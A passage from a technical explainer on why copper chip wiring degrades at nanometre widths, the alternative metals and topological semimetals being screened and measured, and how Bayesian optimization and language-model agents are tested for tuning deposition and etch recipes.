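Copper also takes up only part of the line, because the line must hold a barrier layer, usually tantalum nitride, and a liner, often cobalt, that helps the copper stick. These two films stop working if their combined thickness is less than about 2 to 3 nanometres. If they take up 2 nanometres on each side, a 20-nanometre line has 16 nanometres left for copper and a 10-nanometre line has 6.

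### Resistivity times mean free path

Researchers rank candidate metals by multiplying bulk resistivity (ρ₀) by mean free path (λ). The reasoning starts from the number of collisions per nanometre. Inside the metal an electron has 1/λ of them. In a line of width d it has roughly another 1/d with the walls. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) adds the two in this way to get an effective mean free path. Since resistivity is proportional to the number of collisions per nanometre, the resistivity of the line is:

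ρ(d) = ρ₀ × (1 + λ/d) = ρ₀ + ρ₀λ/d

When d is much smaller than λ, the second term dominates and the resistivity is close to ρ₀λ/d, so the metal with the smallest ρ₀λ conducts best at a given width. *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) explains that ρ₀λ remains the constant of proportionality in fuller models, which also account for surface roughness and grain size. A short mean free path alone is not enough, because it also means that electrons collide often inside the metal, which makes ρ₀ high.

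The product ρ₀λ is also easy to calculate. In the simplest theory of metals, ρ₀ = mv/(ne²λ), where n is the number of conduction electrons per unit volume and m, v and e are an electron's mass, speed and charge. Multiplying both sides by λ gives ρ₀λ = mv/(ne²), which doesn't depend on λ. A program can therefore calculate the product from the electron energies and speeds that DFT provides. It doesn't have to simulate the electrons' collisions with vibrating atoms, which would take far more computing.

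This shortcut assumes that all electrons have the same mean free path. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Validation of constant mean free path and relaxation time approximations* by calculating the collisions explicitly for seven metals. The typical error in ρ₀λ was 1.41 × 10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m², about a fifth of copper's value of roughly 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m², with visible deviations for palladium and platinum. The shortcut is accurate enough to rule out poor conductors, but a candidate that it estimates to be 5% better than copper may not be better.

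In 2016 Daniel Gall of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute calculated the product of resistivity and electron mean free path for the twenty most conductive elements. He predicted that in the narrowest wires, rhodium, iridium and nickel would conduct 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6 times as well as copper, while molybdenum, cobalt and ruthenium would roughly match it. But when measured on single-crystal layers, the product was considerably larger than calculated for many metals. Gall took this as a sign that the classical models break down at around 10 nanometres. The measurements favoured iridium, followed by ruthenium and rhodium.

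A comparison of copper and ruthenium shows how the formula works. Suppose bulk copper has a resistivity of 1.7 microohm-centimetres (µΩ·cm) and bulk ruthenium 7.6. Their mean free paths are 39 and 6.7 nanometres, the values used in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (Maeng, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Each line is twice as tall as it is wide. The copper line loses 2 nanometres to the barrier and liner on each side and at the bottom, while ruthenium needs neither. In the formula, d is the width of the metal alone.

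| | Copper, 20 nm line | Ruthenium, 20 nm line | Copper, 10 nm line | Ruthenium, 10 nm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of metal | 16 nm | 20 nm | 6 nm | 10 nm |
| Resistivity | 5.8 µΩ·cm | 10.1 µΩ·cm | 12.8 µΩ·cm | 12.7 µΩ·cm |
| Resistance per micrometre | 96 Ω | 127 Ω | 1,180 Ω | 635 Ω |

Copper is the better choice at 20 nanometres, but at 10 nanometres ruthenium has about half the resistance, mainly because it needs no barrier. If copper could fill the whole 10-nanometre line, its resistivity would be 8.3 µΩ·cm, well below ruthenium's 12.7. Under these assumptions, the two would become equal only at a width of less than 3 nanometres. ρ₀λ therefore captures only part of the case for ruthenium, and thinning copper's barrier could reduce resistance as much as switching to a new metal. The formula also leaves out grain boundaries, which would raise both resistivities, copper's by more.

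### Cobalt and ruthenium compounds

There are many more compounds than pure metals, and the two screens from Maeng's group ran DFT automatically on hundreds of them, without machine learning. Both started with compounds from the Materials Project database and kept those that were metallic, lay within 0.02 eV per atom of the hull and had no more than 20 atoms in their repeating cell. They then compared each compound with copper on ρ₀λ and on cohesive energy, the energy that holds each atom in the solid. Strongly bound atoms should better resist electromigration, a cause of failure in which current pushes atoms out of place. In both screens, a compound could be up to 20% worse than copper on either measure and still count as promising.

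Maeng and Lee started with 551 compounds of cobalt and one other element. The filters left 143, of which 13 were promising, but only six beat copper on both measures. Chemists had already made five of the 13. One of those five, an alloy of equal parts cobalt and platinum, had outperformed copper in earlier measurements at 10 nanometres or less. Other candidates have obvious drawbacks. One contains toxic beryllium, another contains radioactive technetium, and many are magnetic, so neighbouring wires might disturb each other.

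The ruthenium screen was larger. Maeng and colleagues narrowed 2,106 compounds to 805 and then to 61 promising ones, 23 with two elements and 38 with three. None of the 61 has four elements, mainly because about half of the four-element compounds exceed the limit of 20 atoms per cell. Chemists had made only 14 of the 61.

Whether a compound appears to beat copper can depend on small choices in method, such as how to average values across crystal axes. A compound of three parts ruthenium to one part molybdenum has a ρ₀λ of 4.2 along one axis and 9.2 along the other two (in units of 10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m²). Averaging the conductivities gives 6.6, slightly better than copper's 6.7, while averaging the resistivities gives 7.6, which is worse. The first average suits a material in which current can take many parallel paths through the grains. In a line one grain wide, the current has to pass through every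 grain, one after another, so the second average may be more accurate.

Both screens also model perfectly ordered crystals. Maeng and Lee chose these because atoms mixed at random scatter electrons, so an ordered compound sets an upper limit on conductivity. But about a third of the predicted compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made were disordered. Several of the best ruthenium candidates contain similar metals, such as iridium or rhodium, whose atoms may also mix at random with the ruthenium.

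### Conductors that carry current on their surfaces

Another group of materials, topological semimetals, might avoid the size effect altogether. The pattern of electron energies inside these crystals guarantees conducting states on their surfaces. Obstacles do not easily turn back electrons in some of these states, because an electron's direction of travel is linked to its spin or to the surface it is on. As the wire shrinks, the surface carries a larger share of the current, and the resistivity can fall.

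The product ρ₀λ cannot identify materials that conduct well along their surfaces because it describes only a material's interior. In *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated surface conduction directly. They searched the literature and databases of topological materials, mostly for elements and two-element compounds. They kept the non-magnetic materials that chemists had already made or that were predicted to be thermodynamically stable (on the convex hull).

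They ran DFT on each compound and converted the result into a tight-binding model, which describes a material by how easily electrons hop between nearby atoms. This model requires far less computation than DFT, so they could simulate nanowires containing hundreds of atoms and compute their transmission, which measures how readily electrons pass from one end to the other. A typical wire was 16 unit cells long, 8 wide and 5 high.

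To separate the surface from the interior, the group made each wire narrower in steps and fitted a straight line to the results:

transmission = surface part + width × interior part per unit width

Removing a layer from the middle reduces the interior's contribution but leaves both surfaces in place. For example, if the transmission were 10 at a width of 8 cells and 6 at a width of 4, each cell would contribute 1, and extending the line to zero width would leave 2, the contribution of the surfaces.

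Repeating this for different materials, surfaces, current directions and electron energies produced about 3,000 values. The group used CHGNet, the machine-learned potential from the hafnium and zirconium search, to estimate the energy needed to create each surface. These energies are a rough guide to which surfaces a real crystal would form. The best new candidates were titanium sulfide (TiS), zirconium diboride (ZrB₂) and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten (MoN, TaN and WN).

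These candidates would conduct in different ways. TiS has a ρ₀λ of 37 to 41, about six times copper's, so it would be a poor wire unless its surfaces carried much of the current. The group calls this comparable to the best directional conductors, but its example, an oxide of platinum and cobalt, has a value of only 13.3. MoN has a value of 2.1 to 2.8, so its interior alone would conduct well in a narrow line, and Tyner and colleagues expect the interior to carry most of the current. That value would be lower than any elemental metal's, which is a reason to check it. The resistivities and mean free path calculated in *Topological Metal MoP Nanowire for Interconnect* (2022) for molybdenum phosphide, a closely related compound, give a ρ₀λ of 10 to 14.

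The group also tested rough surfaces by deleting unit cells at random. Raising the share of missing surface cells from 1% to 5% reduced surface transmission by 48% in TiS, 65% in ZrB₂ and 75% in MoN. The drop was 51% in niobium arsenide (NbAs), a well-studied topological semimetal. Topological protection therefore keeps a rough surface conducting, but roughness can still cut surface transmission by half or more.

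At the end of the study, the group trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict surface transmission from a compound's elements and crystal symmetry. Its mean squared error was 0.03 on the 20% of compounds held back for testing. Tyner and colleagues suggest using the model on large sets of predicted crystals such as GNoME. But a random split can put one of two closely related compounds, such as niobium arsenide and tantalum arsenide, in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on unfamiliar chemistry.

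The group knew of no reported synthesis of TiS and no measurement of its conductivity. The only evidence that anyone can make it is its place on the convex hull, and Prein and colleagues' data showed that this is a weak guide to whether a material can be made.

### Measured wires

The wires with measured drops in resistivity are made of niobium arsenide, niobium phosphide (NbP) and cobalt silicide (CoSi), which researchers were already studying before this screen.

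Cheon, Kiani and colleagues (2025), in *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects*, pressed hot NbAs into a mould with pores 40 nanometres wide. The resulting single-crystal wires had an average resistivity of 9.7 µΩ·cm at room temperature, a third to a quarter of the value in the best bulk crystals. This confirms the unusual trend, but the wires are still more resistive than copper of the same width. The formula above gives about 3.4 µΩ·cm for copper 40 nanometres wide, and doubling that to account for grain boundaries would still give a lower resistivity than that of the NbAs wires. The group compares its wires with the much narrower copper lines on advanced chips.

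The theory matched the measured drop only when Cheon and colleagues assumed that surface electrons travel about 100 times as long between collisions as interior ones. Chip.pl's *Amerykanie mają alternatywę dla miedzi w mikrochipach. Ma właściwości, które trudno pojąć* (2026) reported that a later version of the work reached diameters of about 10 nanometres. It also describes NbAs itself as unlikely to enter commercial chips because arsenic compounds are toxic.

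Niobium phosphide (NbP) contains no arsenic. *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (Khan, Ramdas and colleagues, 2025) reports a resistivity of about 34 µΩ·cm for non-crystalline films deposited at 400 °C and less than 5 nanometres thick. A Stanford team has now cut NbP films into ribbons 5 to 6 nanometres wide and about 1.5 nanometres thick, and found that the resistivity falls as the ribbons narrow, according to IT-Online's *Nanoscale wires could make computer chips more efficient* (2026). UA.News' *Stanford makes nanowires with lower resistance as they narrow* gives 18 µΩ·cm at a cross-section of about 9 square nanometres. The formula gives 24 µΩ·cm for a copper wire of the same area, 3 nanometres across, and a real copper line that narrow would have no room for its barrier. However, the team grew the ribbons on sapphire over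 a layer of niobium, and it still has to remove or thin that layer and grow the material on silicon or silicon oxide.

CoSi has come closest to normal manufacturing. IBM's *Resistivity scaling study of topological CoSi wires for interconnects beyond copper* (2026) describes wires made on 200-millimetre wafers with standard chipmaking processes, the smallest about 6 nanometres across. Nearly single-crystal wires with cross-sections below about 100 square nanometres had about 80% lower resistivity than micrometre-scale wires. An 80% drop does not by itself make a material a good conductor, since one that starts at 100 µΩ·cm would still be at 20. Wires made of randomly oriented grains improved less, and their resistivity approached that of a bulk single crystal when their cross-sections were below about 200 square nanometres.

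A team led by The Hong Kong Polytechnic University reported much lower resistivities. Its single-crystal CoSi film measured 7.0 µΩ·cm at a thickness of one micrometre and 0.72 µΩ·cm at 20 nanometres, according to Electronics For You's *Cobalt Silicide Wiring Beats Copper Tenfold At 20 Nanometres*. The second figure is less than half the resistivity of bulk copper, which would be remarkable if other laboratories can reproduce it. The team also used CoSi wiring in a ring oscillator, a simple test circuit that switches back and forth continuously. The oscillator ran at the same frequency as one with ordinary metal wiring, which shows that CoSi works in a circuit but not that it makes the circuit faster.

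In 2020, IBM researchers used calculations to propose topological semimetals for chip wiring. The wires on 200-millimetre wafers followed six years later. Faster screening of materials would have done little to shorten that gap, because CoSi was already a candidate for much of it.

### What the screens leave out

Tyner and colleagues calculated transmission at absolute zero, where atoms don't vibrate enough to scatter electrons. They argued that the ranking should still hold at room temperature because vibrations affect topological surface states only weakly. The NbAs measurements support this for one material. At 2 kelvin, a nanowire and bulk crystals both had a resistivity of about 5 µΩ·cm. At room temperature, the wire's resistivity was only about 8 µΩ·cm, while the crystals' was 49 or more. Nearly all of the wire's advantage therefore came from an effect that a calculation at absolute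 zero leaves out. Such a screen could also give a high rank to a material that scatters electrons strongly when warm.

The same material can behave very differently depending on which crystal plane forms its surface. In *Framework to identify defect-insensitive electron transport in topological semimetals*, Joyce, Kelley and colleagues (2026) removed each atom in turn from thin model slabs and calculated how much of the current the resulting vacancy scattered. With the (001) surface of CoSi, the best channels lost less than one electron in 1,000, compared with about one in ten for copper. These protected channels disappeared with the (111) surface, and palladium gallium, which has the same crystal structure as CoSi, had none on its (001) surface.

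The energy of the conducting electrons also matters. In NbAs, Joyce and colleagues found the protected channel only within an energy window about 0.03 eV wide. At room temperature, heat alone spreads electron energies by about that much, and missing atoms can shift them further. The new method takes little computing time beyond the initial DFT, so later screens could include these checks.

Some non-topological candidates also conduct better in some directions than in others. The oxide in *Overcoming Quantum Resistivity Scaling in Nanoscale Interconnects Using Delafossite PdCoO2* (2025) consists of alternating metallic and insulating planes and should conduct much better than copper below 5 nanometres. But a chip also needs vertical connections between its wiring layers, and a crystal oriented for the horizontal wires would conduct poorly in the vertical connections.

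Most screens assume a perfect crystal, but films deposited on a chip usually consist of many grains. In CoSi, these grains can also differ in handedness, because its crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Lanzillo, Garate and Chen (2026) calculated in *Grain-Boundary Scattering between Chiral Domains in Chiral Topological Semimetal CoSi* that some surface electrons cross a boundary almost undisturbed if both grains have the same handedness. If the handedness differs, the boundary diverts them to the opposite surface, where some turn back. The same group had earlier calculated that such a boundary reduces surface conduction by about 55%. Boundaries between grains of the same handedness take less energy to form and may be more common, but manufacturers would still need a way to favour one form across a wafer.

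Lanzillo and colleagues also found that surface conduction largely disappears in CoSi films thinner than about four unit cells, or 1.8 nanometres, because the two surfaces begin to merge. They note that their calculated fall in resistance resembles IBM's measurements. But the calculation covers films 1 to 4 nanometres thick, and the wires in those measurements were roughly 10 to 20 nanometres across, so the agreement supports the general trend without testing the model at a matching size.

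**Adhesion and chemical stability.** A wire has to stick to the insulator without reacting with it. Tyner and colleagues estimated whether each leading compound would react with silicon dioxide, a stand-in for the more complicated low-k insulators on real chips. Air can also change a material quickly. The resistivity of the NbAs nanowires roughly doubled within a day, probably because an oxide formed on the surface, which carries much of the current. The Stanford team covered its NbP with silicon nitride to protect it from air.

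**Deposition temperature.** The factory adds the wiring after it has made the transistors, which limits how hot the process can get. According to Stanford University's *A new ultrathin conductor for nanoelectronics* (2025), the 400 °C used for NbP films is compatible with chip production, whereas the best earlier candidates needed precise crystals formed at very high temperatures. The NbAs wires formed at 700 °C and 200 megapascals, conditions a factory could not use on a finished layer of transistors.

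A film can be grown at a suitable temperature and still not be useful. *Fabrication and characterization of single-crystalline CoSn (10-10) kagome metal thin films* (2025) describes growing a cobalt–tin compound that conducts about ten times better along one axis than another. Aligning the crystal required temperatures above 350 °C and a layer of ruthenium underneath. The films were too rough for the researchers to accurately measure how resistivity changed with thickness, the property that had made the compound interesting.

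## Choosing experiments to tune a process step

A good material can still make a poor film, as the rough cobalt–tin layers showed. For each process step, engineers have to find a recipe that deposits or etches the material evenly and to the right dimensions. Every attempt uses a wafer, tool time and a measurement. An algorithm is useful if it reaches a working recipe in fewer attempts than an engineer would, or with less of the engineer's time.

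### Why recipe data are scarce

A plasma etching tool with 11 settings, each with ten possible values, has 100 billion possible recipes. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research estimate in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023) that testing one recipe costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, the tool and electron microscopy, so engineers usually test only about a hundred. Semiconductor Engineering calls this shortage of data the "little data problem". A flexible model trained on a hundred points tends to memorise them instead of learning the trend, so it predicts new recipes poorly.

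Engineers know some of the physics, which lets them rule out most of the 100 billion recipes without a test. For example, when they etch a hole in silicon dioxide, fluorocarbon gases both remove the oxide and leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the side walls. If the hole bulges in the middle, an engineer may guess that the coating is too thin there and cut the flow of oxygen, which removes the coating. Engineers also tend to change only one or two settings at a time so that they can tell which setting affected the result, but they may then miss a recipe that works only when three or four settings are changed together.

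### How Bayesian optimization works

Bayesian optimization is a standard method for choosing experiments when each one costs a lot. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics.

The method starts from a prior, an assumption about the results made before any data exist. It consists of an expected value, an estimate of how far results typically lie from that value, and a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the results of two recipes should agree. Under the usual kernel, similar recipes should give similar results, and the result of one recipe should be of little help in predicting the result of a very different one.

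A Gaussian process then combines the prior with the measurements. It is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every recipe, including those nobody has tried. For one measurement without noise, the calculation is short:

predicted result = expected value + ρ × (measured result − expected value)

uncertainty = typical spread × √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation that the kernel assigns to the measured recipe and the new one. It is 1 for identical recipes and close to 0 for very different ones. With more measurements, the same calculation uses matrices, but a computer still finishes it in far less time than processing a wafer takes.

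An acquisition rule uses each recipe's predicted result and uncertainty to choose which recipe to try next. One common rule, the upper confidence bound, multiplies the uncertainty by a chosen weight, adds it to the predicted result and picks the recipe with the highest total. If a lower result is better, the rule subtracts the weighted uncertainty and picks the recipe with the lowest value. The engineer or a robot runs the chosen recipe and adds the result to the data, and the program calculates again.

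Suppose an engineer expects films to score 50 for quality, give or take 10. The first film, grown at 300 °C, scores 62. The program then compares two temperatures for the next film.

| Next temperature | ρ | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 °C | 0.9 | 60.8 | 4.4 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| 400 °C | 0.1 | 51.2 | 9.9 | 61.1 | 71.1 |

With a weight of 1, the program stays close to the good result and tries 310 °C. With a weight of 2, it explores and tries 400 °C. Neither weight is always right, because a program that never explores may settle on a mediocre recipe, while one that explores too much wastes wafers.

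The method has weaknesses that matter for chip tools. It must use the same few measurements both to estimate how quickly ρ falls with distance and to make predictions. Each extra setting also adds more untested space, and Leeftink and colleagues consider 11 settings to be near the limit of what the traditional version can handle. They therefore search only a region around the best recipe so far, enlarging it after successes and shrinking it after failures. The most serious weakness is that the expected value is usually the same for every recipe, so the program starts with no information about chemistry.

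### Lam Research's etching game

Kanarik and colleagues measured how much that missing knowledge costs. They built a game in which engineers and algorithms had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The recipe had 11 settings, and six results, such as the width at the top and the amount of mask left, had to meet their targets at once. Players submitted one or more recipes at a time, as a batch, and got the six results back with a picture of the hole. The price followed real costs:

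cost = $1,000 × number of recipes + $1,000 × number of batches

The group first tried 35,000 recipes at random, and about 0.003% worked. That is a rough estimate because it rests on roughly one success. At that rate, a random search would need about 33,000 recipes on average and cost about $67 million, at $2,000 for each single-recipe batch.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three senior ones with more than seven years' experience and three junior ones with less than one. They submitted four recipes per batch on average and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in batches of four at $5,000 per batch.

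The group then ran three kinds of Bayesian optimization 100 times each. Every run began with 32 recipes spread at random across the whole range and continued with one recipe per batch. If Lam charged those 32 as a single batch, they cost $33,000 and left $72,000 of the engineer's budget, enough for the algorithm to choose 36 more. The three algorithms beat the engineer in 0, 2 and 11 of their 100 runs. The most successful used a Gaussian process and a confidence bound. The group stopped most runs at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000. Semiconductor Engineering's statement that unaided algorithms cost more than $700,000 is based on that one run.

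Two of the rules favoured the engineers. They could use the pictures, which the algorithms ignored, and they could share the $1,000 batch fee among several recipes. With batches of four, the algorithm could have tested 56 recipes for its $72,000 instead of 36, but it would have had to choose all four recipes in a batch before seeing results from any of them.

The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer partway through. The total cost then has two parts:

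total = engineer's spending before the handover + algorithm's spending after it

Collecting more data raises the engineer's part of the cost and lowers the algorithm's. Suppose that if the engineer spends $20,000 before handing over, the algorithm needs another $70,000 of experiments. If the engineer spends $35,000, it needs $20,000, and if the engineer spends $60,000, it needs $15,000. The totals are $90,000, $55,000 and $75,000, which form a V on a graph. The engineer should stop when spending another $1,000 on experiments would cut the algorithm's cost by less than $1,000.

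Lam's group tested five handover points along the engineer's winning run, and the total cost fell and then rose as the handover came later. At the earliest point, the best algorithm finished for less than $105,000 in only 43% of its runs. All three algorithms did best at the third point, where the Gaussian-process algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000. Costs rose after that because the engineer had begun slow fine-tuning, and correcting one of the six results often spoiled another. The engineer's experience no longer helped much at that stage, while the algorithm could change many settings at once.

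Along with data, the engineer gave the algorithms a narrower range for the settings. Inside that range, 0.27% of random recipes worked, 90 times the share in the full range. If the narrowing itself had cost nothing, random guessing in the narrower range would have reached the target within $105,000 about 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best unaided algorithm in the full range. Narrowing the range therefore helped at least as much as using a better search algorithm.

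The $52,000 figure is also somewhat optimistic, because it is the lowest of 15 combinations of algorithm and handover point, and a factory would have to choose its combination before seeing the results. Kanarik told Semiconductor Engineering that handing over slightly too early or too late still saves money, but nobody has shown how to identify the right moment in advance. Savings also varied with the engineer and algorithm in each pair. The group expects the right-hand side of the V to disappear if the target is looser, and to dominate when engineers are only retuning an existing recipe for another tool.

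Halving the cost does not halve the time. If the handover came after $25,000, that money would buy five batches of four, and the other $27,000 would buy 13 batches of one. The project would then need 18 batches in sequence, compared with 21 for the engineer alone, so at one batch a day it would finish only three days earlier.

All the wafers were simulated. Lam adjusted its simulator until it qualitatively reproduced the trends of real etching, and simulated wafers were the only affordable way to repeat each condition 100 times. But the group says that process noise and drift, among other factors, could change the best handover point. Kanarik said that Lam had begun using the approach for real etches on silicon wafers, but gave no figures.

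Engineers may also find it hard to leave the algorithm alone, because it changes many settings at once without explanation and sometimes tries recipes that look worse than the last one. Stepping in at that point may raise the cost.

### Whether language models can supply the missing knowledge

Large language models are trained on textbooks and papers about etching and deposition, so they might start with some of the engineer's knowledge. To tune a recipe, the model works as an agent. A program sends it the results so far, the model replies with new settings in a fixed format, and the program checks them and passes them to the tool. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes such a connection to a real ALD reactor at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. According to the review, a language model can give different answers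 to the same question. This is a bigger problem in a chip factory than in a laboratory, because contamination or low yield may go unnoticed for several process steps.

Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, measured this variation in January with two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5. The agent had to choose how long to let each of the two ALD gases into a simulated reactor. If the doses are too short, some surface sites stay empty and the film grows too little per cycle. If they are too long, the process wastes gas and time. The simulator calculated growth as:

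growth per cycle = maximum × (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − ab), where a = e^(−k₁t₁) and b = e^(−k₂t₂)

The t values are the two dose times in seconds, and the k values are the speeds of the two reactions. For the fastest process in the test, k₁ is 5 and k₂ is 4. Doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of the maximum, and doses of 2 seconds give 99.96%.

Yanguas-Gil tested the models on five processes with first guesses of 0.2 and 2 seconds, running each model ten times in every condition. Most conditions took 10 to 15 experiments on average, about as many as human experts report. The lowest averages can reflect a good first guess. GPT-5 averaged only 4.7 experiments on the fastest process from the 2-second guess, but that guess was already at the maximum according to the formula, so the agent only had to confirm it.

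A poor first guess worsened the results more. On the slowest process, starting from 0.2 seconds, o3 needed 26 experiments on average and settled on doses that gave 92% of the maximum growth, while GPT-5 used 18 and reached only 86%. Both reached 99% when they started from 2 seconds. The growth curve flattens gradually, and the agents often took a small improvement as a sign that it was already flat. At 86%, a film that should be 2 nanometres thick after 20 cycles would be 1.72 nanometres. It would also lose ALD's main advantage, because its thickness would depend on how much gas reached each spot.

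Repeated runs differed widely. On that slowest process, o3's chosen dose of the first gas averaged 3.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second. In three of ten runs on the fastest process, it recommended doses it had never tried. Some of the simulated processes had a fault that made the film keep growing as long as the gas flowed, so no dose was long enough. The agent recognised this in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on the size of the fault. Its written reasoning was usually sound, but in the runs where it missed the fault, it tended not to test doses long enough to reveal it.

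A hint about the process helped o3 more than rereading its earlier reasoning did. With no first guess, o3 needed 21 experiments to tune a process with one slow reaction. Telling it that the first gas had a low vapour pressure cut that to 13, while letting it reread its earlier reasoning instead cut it to 18. The models could recognise a saturated ALD process but lacked the numbers for a particular reactor. Yanguas-Gil concludes that they have no significant advantage over simple rules or conventional machine learning for fully automatic tuning, and sees their strength as responding to requests in ordinary language.

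Later work has tested newer models on a different kind of recipe. Light blurs and shifts the shapes a scanner prints, so chipmakers use software that distorts the mask in advance to compensate. The recipe is the set of instructions for that software, with general settings and sometimes thousands of lines of rules for particular shapes. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for inspecting the layout and a commercial lithography simulator. After each trial, the model wrote down lessons from the results and consulted those notes before the next one.

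They tested it on 20 small pieces of an academic 45-nanometre design, with ten trials for each, and measured the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position. The average fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on the gate layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on the first metal layer. On the same layers, Bayesian optimization reached 17.9 and 21.8, and the best general-purpose agent reached 16.5 and 17.8.

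Most of VPEvolve's gain did not depend on learning between trials. A version with the same tools and written guidance but no memory of earlier trials still reached 8.1 nanometres on the gate layer and 16.1 on the metal layer, or 79% and 93% of the full system's improvement, respectively. This suggests that a language model can use engineering knowledge well when someone supplies it in a convenient form.

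Li and colleagues repeated the test with six other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the six was its developer's most capable model. All six improved the recipes, with averages of 7.7 to 10.3 nanometres on the gate layer and 16.7 to 17.4 on the metal layer. None matched Qwen3.6-27B, which the group had used for its main results, possibly because the group developed its instructions with that model. The ranking may also be partly due to chance, because the group ran each case only once per model.

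### Tests on real equipment

Agents have also begun to run real deposition tools. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to make mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The tool used sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and onto the sample. The agent received deposition rates from the laboratory's records and wrote recipes in the machine's own programming language. Claude Opus 5 ran the first session, which deposited nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran the rest.

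The first two mirrors had pairs about 8.2 nanometres thick, an error of 20%, because carbon was arriving about 30% faster than the recorded rate. The agent used the measurements to correct the times, which cut the error to 2.26%. A second correction cut it to 0.79%. The agent's use of the language model cost about $42.

The correction was easy to calculate. The carbon layers were 7.0 nanometres thick after 133 seconds and should have been 5.4, so simple proportion gives a new time of about 102 seconds. The agent chose 104. For ruthenium, proportion gives 39 seconds and the agent chose 37. An engineer with a calculator would have done about as well, but the agent also wrote working recipes for an unfamiliar machine and kept them running. It recovered on its own from a pause that the pressure controller caused in five runs in a row. Penkov and colleagues had planned to make a mirror from a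 human-written recipe for comparison but did not, and the result is based on four mirrors.

*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NTT in Japan used Bayesian optimization to grow gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The program chose the temperature, the plasma power and the flows of argon and oxygen. After each run, an optical measurement gave the film's Urbach energy, which rises with disorder in the material. The 56th run produced the best film, with an Urbach energy of 182 millielectronvolts (meV), compared with 280 meV for the best earlier sputtered film. Repeating the recipe gave 184 meV.

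The group then trained a random forest on the data to see how the four settings combined. Their effects were mostly independent and additive, except that temperature and oxygen interacted. This suggested tuning the settings one by one, then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. A person following this procedure reached 182 meV after 65 runs and 163 meV after 85. The optimizer had stopped at 66 runs and might also have improved with more, but the engineers could clearly use what they learned from its data to tune the process without it.

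The automated system reached 182 meV in about 8 working days. Wakabayashi and colleagues estimate that a person working by hand would need about 22, or 2.7 times as long. Most of the saving came from doing at least seven runs a day instead of three. Needing 56 runs instead of 65 accounts for a factor of only 1.16. The person benefited from the rule that the optimizer's data had revealed, so the optimizer would probably have saved more runs compared with unguided trial and error. Still, a laboratory could get most of this gain from robots and automatic measurement, without any machine learning.

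In *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition*, Udovenko, Mercer and colleagues (2026) converted an older chamber at Pennsylvania State University for automated deposition. Ferroelectric films are useful for memory because they keep an electric polarisation after the voltage is off. The group wanted a film whose polarisation flips at a lower electric field. It grew four films with random settings and used a Gaussian process to choose the settings for ten more. Its selection rule was simpler than a confidence bound, in that it tested a recipe if the model predicted an improvement of at least 5%, and otherwise tested the recipe with the greatest uncertainty.

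The best film, the seventh of the ten, flipped at 2.3 million volts per centimetre. The model predicted that more power on the scandium source would lower the field further, but the group had capped that power for safety. The search therefore found the best recipe within the limits, and a better one may exist outside them. The group did not compare the method with an engineer or a random search, so the experiment does not show whether it reduced the number of films needed.

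Leeftink and colleagues came closest to factory conditions. They tuned an industrial laser machine from the equipment maker ASMPT that cuts finished wafers into separate chips. The recipe had 11 settings across three laser passes and had to produce clean cuts and strong chips. Testing strength means breaking at least 20 chips per recipe, so the program first learned from microscope images which recipes avoided damage and only then began the strength tests. When it moved from bare silicon to production wafers, it reused what it had learned about the problem's general structure, which is another way to supply prior knowledge.

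On production wafers, the program went through 117 rounds with images alone and 57 with strength tests, which took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually takes two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the program saved no calendar time or wafers, but it replaced weeks of expert work with a technician's work. The best recipe the final model suggested cut 3.25 wafers an hour, 8% more than the engineer's 3.01.

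Most of this equipment is very different from a production tool for 300-millimetre wafers. A production recipe has to give nearly the same result at the centre and edge of every wafer and inside every tiny trench, across thousands of wafers and several copies of the tool. An optimizer that receives only one number per film cannot determine whether a recipe meets any of these requirements.

| Test | Equipment and sample | Work people did in each cycle | Difference from a 300 mm production tool |
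|---|---|---|---|
| Penkov and colleagues | laboratory chamber, glass | loaded the sample, had it measured elsewhere and analysed the scan | flat layers on one small sample at a time |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | laboratory chamber with a robot arm, 2-inch wafers | loaded up to five wafers and carried each film to the optical bench | about 1/35 of the wafer area, no patterned structures |
| Udovenko and colleagues | converted laboratory chamber, 4-inch wafers | loaded each wafer and measured the film | about 1/9 of the area, several hours per film |
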